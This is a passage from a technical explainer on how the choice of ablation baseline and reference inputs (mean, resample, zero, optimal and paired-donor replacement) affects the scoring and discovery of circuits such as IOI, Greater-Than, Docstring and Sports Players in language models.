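The size of the averaging set matters for a related reason. An average over a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names. In the additive model of Example 1, replacing a component with the average of $n$ independent donors gives an expected squared error of

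$$\sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big)$$

With one donor this is the resampling loss, $2\sigma^2$. With seven it is $1.14\sigma^2$, and as the number of donors grows it approaches the mean-ablation loss, $\sigma^2$. A "mean" over a handful of prompts therefore lies between resample and mean ablation. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI score rose steadily as they added ABC prompts, so the published 87% depends partly on how many prompts went into each average.

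Switching from replacing heads to replacing connections had a large effect, though it is separate from the choice of replacement values. Replacing only the heads outside the circuit leaves every connection between the 26 circuit heads intact, including those the published account doesn't use. Replacing connections removes the unused ones too. With token positions also specified, the median score was well above 100%, so the circuit usually scored higher than the whole model even though less of the model was left intact. Some of the unused connections presumably work against the correct name. Miller and colleagues find the high score worrying because the version with specified connections and positions is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues claimed.

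A researcher who switched from ablating heads with averages to ablating connections with donor values would thus make two changes that push the score in opposite directions, and could infer little about the effect of either from the final score.

### The spread behind the average

The middle half of the scores for individual IOI prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this large because they are divided by the intact model's logit difference. If the logit difference in favor of "Mary" is 0.01 in the intact model and 2 in the circuit, the score is 20,000%.

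The order of averaging matters for the same reason. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences before taking the percentage. Both averages here are 2.5, so the result is 100%. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The circuit is off by 1 on each prompt, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel completely when the differences are averaged first.

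Miller and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. They found this variation under mean ablation, the baseline used for the original result, so switching baselines would not remove the need to report the worst cases.

Wang and colleagues' own comparison also shows the limits of judging a circuit by its average logit difference. They built a simpler circuit without the backup name movers (the heads that copy the name when the name movers are gone) and without the heads that lower the right answer's score. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the intact model's 3.56, closer than the full 26-head circuit, which was off by 0.46. Wang and colleagues still preferred the larger circuit because of a second test, in which they removed the same heads from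 the circuit and the whole model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The simpler circuit did badly when they removed a whole class of heads, because it lacked the model's backups. Both circuits failed when they searched for the most damaging removals, with gaps of up to 3.09 for the larger one.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found the backup heads, but by setting heads to zero instead of to their averages. Zeroing the three name movers changed the gap between the two names by 0.28, from an original 2.57. Zeroing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The change of 0.28 is about 11%, compared with 5% in the original study. The extra loss may not come from zeroing, because the intact models' averages also differ, so the two studies probably used different prompts. The main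 observation, that other heads make up for most of the loss, holds in both studies.

### The Docstring circuit

The Docstring task comes from a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. Each prompt contains a Python function followed by the start of its documentation. In one example, the function's arguments include "file, run, client" in that order, and the documentation has described "file" and "run", so the model should continue with "client". The original researchers inserted clean activations into whole heads, ignored token positions, and counted how often the correct name had the highest score.

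When Miller and colleagues replaced connections, the circuit did much better with averages than with donors. They think the original researchers might have trusted their circuit significantly less if they had used donors for connections, and more if they had used averages.

The scoring may add to the difference, because the list of wrong answers in this task includes some of the donor prompt's argument names. In the example above, "text" appears in both the donor's documentation and the list, so a donor activation that promotes "text" can directly turn a right answer into a wrong one. An average over many prompts with random names doesn't promote any single wrong name. In IOI, the donor's names aren't used in the score.

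Treating token positions separately also had a large effect. The published circuit specifies the positions at which each connection matters, but the original test did not use that information. When Miller and colleagues used it, the scores were low for both heads and connections. They infer that the model does a significant part of the computation at positions the published circuit leaves out. If so, the circuit is incomplete, and no choice of replacement value would fix that.

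Circuits for the same kind of task can be even more sensitive in larger models. One Llama-3.2-3B circuit scored 0.00 under mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* trains models so that fewer connections carry a behaviour. Circuits of matched accuracy from models without that training were about as sensitive with a similar share of connections ablated, which suggests that the training isn't what makes the circuits fragile. The comparison circuits that still worked after a change of baseline generally kept most of the model.

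This suggests that circuit size is part of the explanation. When a circuit keeps only a few hundred connections, replacement values make up nearly all of its components' input, so changing them has more effect than in a circuit that keeps most of the model, where they are a small part of the input. The scores of the most compact circuits, which are the easiest to explain, may therefore depend most on the baseline.

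### The Sports Players circuit

The result that changed most in Miller and colleagues' re-tests came from a Google DeepMind study of factual recall, which examined how the language model Pythia 2.8B looks up which sport an athlete plays. The team used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, with prompts such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" followed by "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of". An answer counts as correct if the right sport has the highest score of the three.

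The circuit's accuracy was 0% with donors and much higher under mean ablation. But the two tests also give different scores when every part of the model is replaced. Using averages gives about 33%, the same as guessing among three sports, while using donors gives 0%, because each donor prompt is about an athlete in a different sport and the model confidently names the wrong one.

That floor depends on the rule for choosing donors. If the researchers drew donors at random and the three sports were equally common, a third of the donors would share the tested athlete's sport, so the fully ablated model would be right about a third of the time just by repeating the donor's answer. A score of 0% under the paired rule therefore means that the model always gives the donor's sport, not that the circuit carries less information than a guess.

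Miller and colleagues do not count the result against the original study, because its aim was to find where the model recalls the fact, and not to list everything needed to produce the answer. The team's published account supports this. It divides the process into three stages:

- The first two layers bring the parts of the athlete's name together at the last token of the name.
- The MLP blocks in the next five layers turn the name into a representation that includes the sport.
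- A few later attention heads, one of them in particular, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

The researchers used both baselines. They found the later heads by patching in activations from prompts about other sports, which is a good way to see which parts distinguish one sport from another. They then used mean ablation to check which parts they could leave out. Replacing the attention outputs from the third layer onwards with their averages hardly affected how well they could read the sport at the athlete's name. With this and another simplification, they could still read the correct sport 85% of the time after seven layers, and up to 94% of the time with more layers.

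The team concluded that the second-layer MLP block, which was tested both ways, matters little. Replacing its output with a donor's had a small effect on the intact model's logit difference. Replacing it with an average lowered the simplified circuit's accuracy from 85% to 81%, or from 94% to 90% with more layers. A claim about one component can hold under two baselines even when a claim about the whole complement does not.

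### The mechanism that decides to output a name

Miller and colleagues use IOI to explain what these differences mean. To complete the sentence with "Mary", the model has to determine first that a name should come next, and then which name. They suggest that researchers use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the first step, and mean ablation if they want to take that step as given and include only the second.

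The reasoning follows Wang and colleagues' original argument for mean ablation. A name mover head outputs some name on every ABC prompt, so averaging its activations mostly cancels out the particular names but keeps the information that a name comes next. Zero ablation removes both. Wang and colleagues also reported that zero ablation gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the average activation as a fixed part of their input.

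That last possibility complicates the suggestion. If a circuit fails under zero ablation, the failure does not show whether the circuit lacks the mechanism that makes the model predict a name or only some other constant that the later layers need.

The logit difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't measure whether a circuit helps predict that a name should come next, whichever baseline the researcher uses. To test for that step, the researcher would need both zero ablation and a score that depends on the other tokens, such as KL divergence or the probability of the correct name.

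Mean ablation preserves the signal that a name is needed, but only because every ABC prompt needs one. Averages over ordinary text would mostly lose that signal, so the suggestion applies specifically to averages over ABC prompts.

### An effect that appears only with donors

Changing the baseline can also change the result of a comparison between circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether a circuit found on one band of inputs works better on that band than circuits found on other bands, which would suggest that the model uses specialised circuits for different inputs. When the researchers replaced activations with donor activations, they found a small but statistically significant advantage in every model they tested. When they used zeros instead, the advantage disappeared, and in two models it reversed. When they used averages, it was not significant in any model. They conclude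 that the advantage depends on the donor activations and is not real specialisation.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison using averages supports it better than the one using zero ablation. Under zero ablation, the circuits' accuracy was at most 0.5% in models with at least 410 million parameters, which is too low for any circuit to show an advantage, even if it is specialised. With averages, the circuits kept an accuracy of 14% to 68% on the band they came from. However, the part that all the circuits share had almost no accuracy in the larger models, so the researchers were measuring advantages from a starting point near zero. A non-significant result may also only mean that the effect is small.

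The experiments also compared ablating individual connections with ablating whole components, as the IOI re-test did. Under zero ablation, the same larger models kept 35% to 90% accuracy when whole source components were ablated, but at most 0.5% when individual connections were. In the IOI re-test, ablating connections instead of whole components had raised the score. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since accuracy cannot exceed 100% but logit difference recovered can. However, no general correction would make scores for components comparable with scores for connections.

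### Single components under six baselines

Miller and colleagues started from complete circuits. Li and Janson also ablated single components of GPT-2 small on IOI, which avoids having to decide what belongs in a circuit. They tested mean, resample and optimal ablation, along with three other baselines. The losses below are KL divergences from the intact model.

Two of the six baselines use averages. One averages over IOI prompts, which all repeat a name, and the other over prompts with three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did. The paired donor prompts also use unrelated names, but otherwise match the tested prompt word for word.

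| Baseline | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with paired donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean, unrelated names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean, IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, inserting the best constant does about a ninth as much damage as inserting zeros and a third as much as inserting averages. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from zeros and averages to spoofing, the harm caused by the inserted values.

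Changing the prompts used to compute the averages made almost no difference here. Averages over IOI prompts can still signal that a name is repeated, but only one component was ablated at a time, so the rest of the model could still detect the repetition. That signal could matter far more if everything outside the circuit were replaced at once.

In the paired row, the optimal loss is at least 88.9% of the paired loss for at least half the components, so the two baselines give similar losses for them. Yet the average paired loss is more than eight times the average optimal loss. Nearly all of that difference must come from the other half of the components, and perhaps from only a few of them. The heads that handle names are the most likely source, since the donor prompts change only the names.

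The last column compares how the baselines rank the components by importance. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Li and Janson use paired donors as the standard because, among the older methods, these conflict least with the rest of the prompt. Optimal ablation agrees most with paired donors, and zero ablation clearly agrees least. The other three have nearly equal correlations, between 0.825 and 0.833. On this evidence, someone who only wants a rough list of important heads has little reason to prefer averages to independent donors. But paired donors are also a baseline, and they test a narrower question than the others, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a ranking is correct.

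### Circuits optimised under each baseline

Li and Janson then looked at circuits for IOI and Greater-Than. For each of four baselines, they searched for circuits with the lowest loss under that baseline, instead of only re-scoring one fixed circuit, so that no baseline would be at a disadvantage because the circuit was chosen for another.

The losses still differed greatly between baselines. Among IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the best loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under paired donors, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

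Their comparison of searched and random circuits covered all four baselines. These circuits were smaller, with 400 to 500 connections for IOI and 200 to 300 for Greater-Than:

| Baseline | IOI, searched | IOI, random | Greater-Than, searched | Greater-Than, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 1.779 | 6.527 | 0.056 | 2.109 |
| Mean | 0.264 | 4.529 | 0.033 | 1.010 |
| Paired counterfactual | 0.191 | 4.264 | 0.021 | 1.785 |
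| Optimal | 0.176 | 2.723 | 0.029 | 0.900 |

Every baseline separates the searched circuits from the random ones by a wide margin, but how good the searched circuits look depends on the baseline. The best IOI circuit of this size would look poor with a loss of 1.779 and fairly complete with a loss of 0.176.

Paired donors gave a lower loss on Greater-Than than the constants fitted for optimal ablation. The proof about optimal ablation allows this result, but the shortened fitting may also have contributed, since Li and Janson report that optimal ablation had the lowest loss on both tasks after full fitting.

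The searched circuit's loss under resampling is nearly seven times its loss under mean ablation on IOI, but less than twice on Greater-Than. The gap is larger on IOI because its prompts follow many templates. A sentence in which Alice gives Bob a bone may receive activations from one in which Charlie and David argue, and the two sentences may differ in length. At most positions, the donor sentence's activation then represents a different word in a different grammatical role. All Greater-Than prompts follow one template, such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", so a donor differs only in its event and years.

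Much of the resampling loss on IOI therefore comes from mismatched sentences and has little to do with which name is the indirect object. Miller and colleagues always drew donors from the same template, so their "resample" scores for IOI come from a different test than Li and Janson's.

### Why hand-made circuits look better with fitted constants

Li and Janson checked how much a search could improve on the circuits that researchers had worked out by hand for the two tasks.

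Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had a 29% lower loss on IOI and a 42% lower loss on Greater-Than. Under the other baselines, searches found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-made ones, whose losses were still 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on Greater-Than.

Li and Janson take this as evidence for their baseline. The hand-made circuits came from careful study of the model, so they arguably contain the parts that matter. If they score poorly under a baseline, the score probably reflects damage from the replacement values, while a good score suggests that the baseline is measuring the right thing.

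The argument assumes that the circuits are good to show that the baseline is good. One could equally assume that the baseline is good and treat the low losses under optimal ablation as evidence for the circuits. The experiment cannot support both conclusions at once because it has no independent check on either.

A less favourable reading is that the hand-made circuits are missing something and the fitted constants make up for it. The fitted constants cannot be helping only by supplying constant values that the later layers need, because averages supply those too, and the circuits do badly with averages. The fitted constants may also avoid pushing the model into unusual states, as Li and Janson think, or they may adjust the surviving parts so that an incomplete circuit performs better than it would in the intact model.

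The results for random circuits are evidence against the simplest version of this second possibility, that fitted constants can make up for whatever a circuit lacks. If they could, random circuits should have improved far more than searched ones. On IOI, fitted constants reduced loss relative to averages by 40% for random circuits and 33% for searched circuits. But a hand-made circuit, unlike a random one, contains most of a working mechanism, and constants might compensate for one missing part of it.

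The poor scores are also harder to dismiss as a result of tuning to one baseline, because the circuits do poorly even under the baselines their discoverers used. Wang and colleagues used averages and donors from ABC prompts, and the Greater-Than researchers used paired donors. One reason for the poor scores may be that the original researchers were looking for parts they could explain, while a search keeps any connection that lowers the loss. Another possible reason is that the IOI circuit consists of attention heads and treats the MLP blocks as part of the wiring between them. Converting it to a list of connections in a graph that includes MLP blocks requires decisions that the original paper did not make, and a poor conversion would raise the loss.

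The result is therefore evidence that the two hand-made circuits are nearly as good as any a search can find when everything outside the circuit is set to well-chosen constants. It is weaker evidence that optimal ablation is the right test. A model with a known circuit could help show whether fitted constants hide missing parts of a circuit. A researcher could delete one necessary part, fit constants for everything outside the remaining circuit, and check whether the loss rises as much as it does with averages. If it hardly rises, the constants are compensating for the missing part, and the good scores of the hand-made circuits would be much less reassuring.

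## Choosing the reference inputs

The reference inputs set the scope of any claim that a researcher tests by replacing activations with averages or donor activations. Whatever the reference inputs share with the tested prompt is also present in the replacement, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it.

### What the replacement keeps

Suppose a component's activation has three parts:

$$a(x) = c + u(s) + w(t)$$

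Here $c$ is the same on all text, $s$ stands for details that the tested prompt shares with every reference input, and $t$ stands for details that vary between them. The average over the reference inputs is

$$\tilde a = c + u(s) + \mathbb{E}_{R}[\,w(t')\,]$$

Subtracting the reference mean from the original activation leaves $w(t) - \mathbb{E}_R[w(t')]$, so mean ablation changes only the $w(t)$ term. A donor from the same reference set also keeps $c + u(s)$, but replaces $w(t)$ with its own $w(t')$. Activations in a real model rarely split this neatly, but the mean still depends on whatever the reference inputs have in common.

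Wang and colleagues chose ABC prompts for IOI with this in mind. The table compares their choice with two other reference sets and with zeros.

| Information a component may carry | Average over IOI prompts | Average over ABC prompts | Average over web text | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant, the same on all text | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| A name comes next | Kept | Kept | Mostly removed | Removed |
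| A name has occurred twice | Kept | Removed | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Which name occurred twice | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

An average over IOI prompts can contain more information about the task than the table shows. If every reference prompt puts the repeated name first, as in "John and Mary ... John", the average also contains the signal that the first name is the repeated one. The duplicate token heads normally supply that signal. A circuit without them could then still pick "Mary", because the name mover heads would get the position to avoid from the replacement values. Mixing both name orders in the average would remove most of this signal, and ABC prompts remove it entirely.

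With ABC prompts, the IOI result is therefore a conditional claim. Given a sentence of this form that calls for a name, the circuit's heads are enough to choose the name that occurs only once.

### Averages over web text

Miller and colleagues advised using zero ablation when the circuit should include the step that determines that a name is needed. One reader objected that replacing activations with their average over web text should work just as well, and that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the dataset is stated. The researchers agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

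The objection is right about the name signal but not about constants. Suppose a component outputs 5 on all text and a further 10 wherever a name comes next, which happens at 2% of positions in web text. At the end of an IOI prompt, its activation is 15. The possible replacements are:

- 15 with an average over ABC prompts
- 5.2 with an average over web text
- 0 with zero ablation

The web-text average removes nearly all of the name signal but keeps the 5, which later layers may depend on. Using both baselines could help explain a failure under zero ablation. If the circuit passes with web-text averages and fails with zeros, it probably lacks only constants. If it passes with ABC averages and fails with web-text averages, it probably lacks something specific to this kind of sentence, such as the mechanism that predicts that a name comes next.

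Researchers who studied circuits in Google's Gemma 2 9B model preferred averages over the task's own prompts because they wanted to leave out mechanisms that are active on every prompt. Their circuits consist of latents, which are features that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations. In a coding task, for example, some latents indicate only that the text is Python. A task average preserves their contribution, so the circuit can omit them. If ablated latents were set to zero instead, the circuit would need every latent that any part of the task depends on, including many that the researchers didn't care about.

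Using averages from Python prompts is a sensible way to get a small circuit, but it limits what the circuit explains. The circuit might not work on the same problem in another language, and testing it only on Python prompts would not reveal this.

### Greater-Than and the year 01

In the Greater-Than task, each pair of prompts holds everything fixed except the last two digits of the start year. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid ending. In each prompt's donor, the start year ends in "01" instead.

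The donor has the same noun, century and grammar, so its activations still carry the information that a two-digit number comes next, along with anything the model infers from the noun. GPT-2 small gives less probability to end years more than 15 to 20 years after the start, which Hanna and colleagues think may reflect how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages usually last. The circuit doesn't have to include any components that compute a typical duration from the noun, because the donor supplies their output.

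Hanna and colleagues scored the model by its probability difference between valid and invalid years. The intact model scored 81.7%. When only the circuit's paths received the real prompt and everything else received the 01 version, the score was 72.7%. When they did the reverse, the score fell to −36.6%.

The negative score shows that the year 01 is not neutral. A uniform guess over all two-digit numbers would average about zero, because the start years range from 02 to 98. A component that receives 01 promotes the years just after 01, which are wrong for most prompts. Using 01 also makes the test uneven, because a model that acts as though the war began in 1701 is still nearly always right when it began in 1705 but usually wrong when it began in 1780.

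Averaging over many start years would remove this push towards early years but keep the other shared information. Averaging over web text would also remove the expectation of a two-digit number, so the circuit would have to include the components that produce it.

### Building a paired prompt

The detail a researcher changes between the two prompts determines which parts of the model the pair can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the options with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A researcher can use a donor in Italian to find the parts that represent the language, or the donor "The Louvre is in" to find the parts that deal with the landmark and its location. To find what makes the model recall a city rather than a country, Heimersheim and Nanda compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

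They also list several ways to alter an IOI prompt. In the table, the original names are "John and Mary ... John".

| Names in the donor | What the comparison traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob ... Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary ... Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Mary and John ... Mary | Which name is the indirect object, with its position fixed |
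| John and Mary ... Alice | Features of the IOI setting, such as the repetition of a name |
| Alice and Bob ... Charlie | All the relevant components |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploring a model, since these narrow down what each component does. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis covers. A researcher who reuses the exploratory prompt pairs for the final test may therefore confirm only part of the hypothesis.

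For multiple-choice questions, comparing a pair of prompts can miss most of what a reader would call the task. Li and Subramani alter each science exam question by reordering the answer choices so that the correct letter changes. The question and the content of the right answer stay the same, so components that recall the relevant science can have similar activations on both prompts. The comparison therefore mainly traces how the model connects the right answer to its letter, and the resulting circuit need not include the science. For arithmetic, they pair each problem with a different one from the same batch, which changes both the numbers and the result, so the same procedure should produce a circuit that includes the calculation.

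Changing a word that seems incidental to the task can affect the result. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines how GPT-2 small tracks the repeated name's position in IOI. The researchers replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the second occurrence of that name with outputs from a donor prompt. When the donor differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", performance fell. When they made three other changes at once but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its average logit difference. The model seems to represent the position partly in relation to the word "and". The usual ABC donors could not have revealed this, because they are made from the same template and have "and" in the same place.

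### Matching tokens, and prompts without a good pair

Researchers insert a donor's activations position by position, so the two prompts should have the same number of tokens and differ at only a few of them. Tokenization can make this difficult even in simple tasks. For example, GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but treats 1700 as one token. Hanna and colleagues excluded years that form a single token. They also did not use the highest or lowest remaining year of each century as a start year, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer the model could normally produce.

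Li and Janson give examples where no good pair may exist. One is a study of the word "not":

- Tested prompt: "Paris is a city in the country of"
- Donor: "Paris is not a city in the country of"

From the third word on, every position receives an activation from a different word. The position of "a" receives the activation for "not", the position of "city" receives the one for "a", and so on, so six of the prompt's eight words are mismatched. Aligning the prompts from the right would match the last six words, but their activations would come from one position later, and the first two words would be mismatched instead. Either way, the shift rather than the negation could cause a fall in the score.

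Their other examples are a pair of directions in reverse order ("make a left turn, then walk forward one block") and a misspelled word, which usually breaks into more tokens than the correct spelling. They expect the problem to grow as researchers move from templates to ordinary text and to broad questions, such as which components keep a model's sentences grammatical. Using the same constant at every position avoids the problem.

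Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) argue in *CircuitKIT* that constructing prompt pairs is the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Their software builds altered prompts from a user's own data. It also offers two search methods that need no second prompt. One learns which components to keep from the model's behaviour on the original prompts, and the other splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the model. These methods help a researcher find a circuit, but testing it by ablation still requires a source of replacement values.

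### Noise instead of a second prompt

An earlier method avoided the need for a second prompt by corrupting the first. In 2022, researchers studying factual recall added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that encode them at the input). They then restored the original activations in one part of the model at a time to see which part brought back the right answer.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model stores facts. With token replacement, the peak hardly stood out. Across the different numbers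 of layers they tried restoring together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

On IOI, the two methods identified different heads as important. Zhang and Nanda looked at the name mover heads to find out why. On clean prompts, these heads give the correct name, "Mary", an average attention weight of 0.58. If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the heads attend to "John" in the same way. If noise is added to the second "John" instead, they divide their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

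Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is the intact model) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that noise removes the information about the name and also disrupts the mechanism that uses it. On some arithmetic tasks, token replacement, not noise, produced the sharper peaks.

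They recommend token replacement where possible and noise where the tokens can't match. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that few researchers still used noise, partly because its effect depends so much on how much is added. With slightly less noise than the original study used, the model can still recover the correct answer.

Zhang and Nanda's results also depended on which tokens they changed. They missed most of the name mover heads when they altered the second "John", but found all three with almost every method when they altered the first "John" and "Mary". They attribute this to different changes tracing different information, so they advise trying several.

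Li and Janson revisited factual recall, replacing the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a constant instead of noise. They fitted the constant on 60% of their prompts and tested it on the rest. They then restored parts of GPT-2 XL and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

| Measurement | Noise | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer with the subject removed (30.6% intact) | 12.3% | 8.7% |
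| Largest recovery from five attention layers at the last token | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average recovery for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The largest recovery with the fitted constant came from layers 30 to 34. Three of these layers also recovered more than 8% each when restored alone, whereas single layers recovered very little with the noise method.

Although the constant was chosen to do little harm, it leaves the correct answer less likely than noise does because it removes all the information about the subject. Adding noise to an embedding leaves the original embedding in the sum, so some of that information survives. This gives the constant an advantage in locating where the model retrieves the fact, since every recovery starts from a prompt that no longer identifies the subject. The constant's sharper peak is weaker evidence in its favor, because nobody has an independent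 record of where GPT-2 XL retrieves these facts, and a method could produce a narrow peak in the wrong place.

### One donor or several

After choosing the reference set, a researcher who uses donors must still decide whether to take all the replacement activations from the same donor. For example, a model might output $b + p - q$, where $p$ and $q$ are either both $+1$ or both $-1$, so the intact output is always $b$. The circuit is $b$.

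If one donor supplies both $p$ and $q$, they still cancel and the error is zero. If two independent donors supply them, the values differ half the time. The output is then wrong by 2, and the average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4 = 2$$

With one donor, the claim is that the values of $p$ and $q$ don't matter as long as both come from the same input. With two donors, the claim is that they don't matter even when they come from different inputs, which is false here because the output depends on whether $p$ and $q$ agree. Mean ablation sets both to zero, so it can't distinguish the two claims.

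Something similar could happen in GPT-2 small, where some heads promote a name and others suppress it. Suppose a circuit left out one head of each kind. A single donor whose answer is "Anna" would make one head promote "Anna" and the other suppress it, so their effects could cancel. With separate donors, one head might promote "Anna" while the other suppressed "Paul", and these effects wouldn't cancel.

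Chan and colleagues regard both choices as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. In causal scrubbing, they use one donor for all the unimportant activations that feed the same important component, and separate donors for those that feed different components. They don't use a separate donor for every activation because they expect the model to need some of the usual correlations between its activations, and because the result would depend on how the researcher draws the graph. In the example above, a researcher could treat $p - q$ as a single component, which is always zero, and the test with two donors would no longer be possible.

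### Reference inputs in integrated gradients

The same dependence exists in methods that measure how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. A widely used one from 2017, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a reference input $x^0$. It moves from one to the other in a straight line and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

$$I_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

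The contributions add up to $F(x) - F(x^0)$, so the method explains a difference between two outputs. If a feature has the same value in both inputs, the factor in front of the integral is zero, so the feature's contribution is zero too. For example, if the reference is a black image, black pixels get zero contribution, even when the model needs them to recognise a black cat.

Take $F = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(3, 2)$, which gives an output of 6:

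| Reference input | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 0 |

All three rows add up to 6 and are correct, but they divide the credit differently. Some automatic circuit searches apply this formula to the model's internal connections. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write it with the altered prompt as the reference. A connection that carries the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much the model relies on it. The pair of prompts can therefore limit a circuit's scope during the search, before anyone ablates the complement.

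### How far circuits change with the prompts

Several studies from 2026 keep the task the same and change the prompts. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to, for example, continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' templates. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. The template also affected the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and for a second model, Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because there are endless ways to express a task.

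Each of these circuits comes from comparing a prompt with an altered version, but there is evidence that these pairs don't fully explain the differences between the circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit from a single run, with no second prompt, by working out which earlier signals made each head attend where it did. The resulting IOI circuits also form clusters, which depend strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller differences in wording in Pythia-160M.

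Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. The versions differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. They compared 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models. Both circuits worked on the other version's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

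In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes that hold them, then answers a question about what is in a particular box. In the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where 1 is a full match with the intact model. Part of the drop could come from the reference inputs, or donors, which supply the replacement values. If every prompt and donor used to find the circuit concerns the first object, the replacement values already encode that position, and the circuit can omit the components that normally find it. Testing the same circuit with donors that concern different positions would show how much this matters.

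Using more varied prompts produces a broader circuit, but not necessarily a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed the box task with addition in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on the box task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box task only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture scores at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for that task. But 98% of its connections also occur in one or both of the specialised circuits, so it looks like two mechanisms joined together. This complicates the advice to confirm a circuit on a wide set of prompts, because doing so can reveal that a circuit is too narrow but can't show that one explanation covers all the prompts.

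Circuits can also differ without reflecting different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports on 75 circuits for a copying task in five models, found on sets of prompts that differed in how common their words were. The circuits contained different connections, but they worked on one another's prompts. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. The search had apparently picked among several sets of connections that would have worked. The same tests did detect separate mechanisms in small models trained to follow two different rules depending on a cue.

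By that standard, Rai and colleagues have stronger evidence than Wu and colleagues, because they test whether circuits transfer. Wu and colleagues rely mainly on how much the circuits' connections overlap. They also describe one case where patching a circuit from one prompt into another to favour plural verbs made the model favour singular ones. But one case doesn't establish how often circuits with little overlap compute different things.

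## Searching for circuits under different baselines

Re-testing a published circuit under a different baseline changes only its score, because its components are already fixed. Many automatic searches, however, use the baseline to choose which components to keep. They compare many possible circuits and prefer those that work well with the replacement values.

A search of this kind looks for the circuit $C$ that minimises

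$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,L(F_C(x))\,\big] + \lambda\,|C|$$

where $F_C$ is the model with everything outside $C$ ablated, $L$ is the loss, $|C|$ is the size of the circuit and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on size. Every component the search leaves out puts its replacement value into the computation, so choosing a circuit also means choosing a set of replacements. A model with 10,000 components has more than $10^{87}$ possible circuits of 30 components. Combinations that give the right answers by accident may be extremely rare, but a search guided by gradients can still find one.

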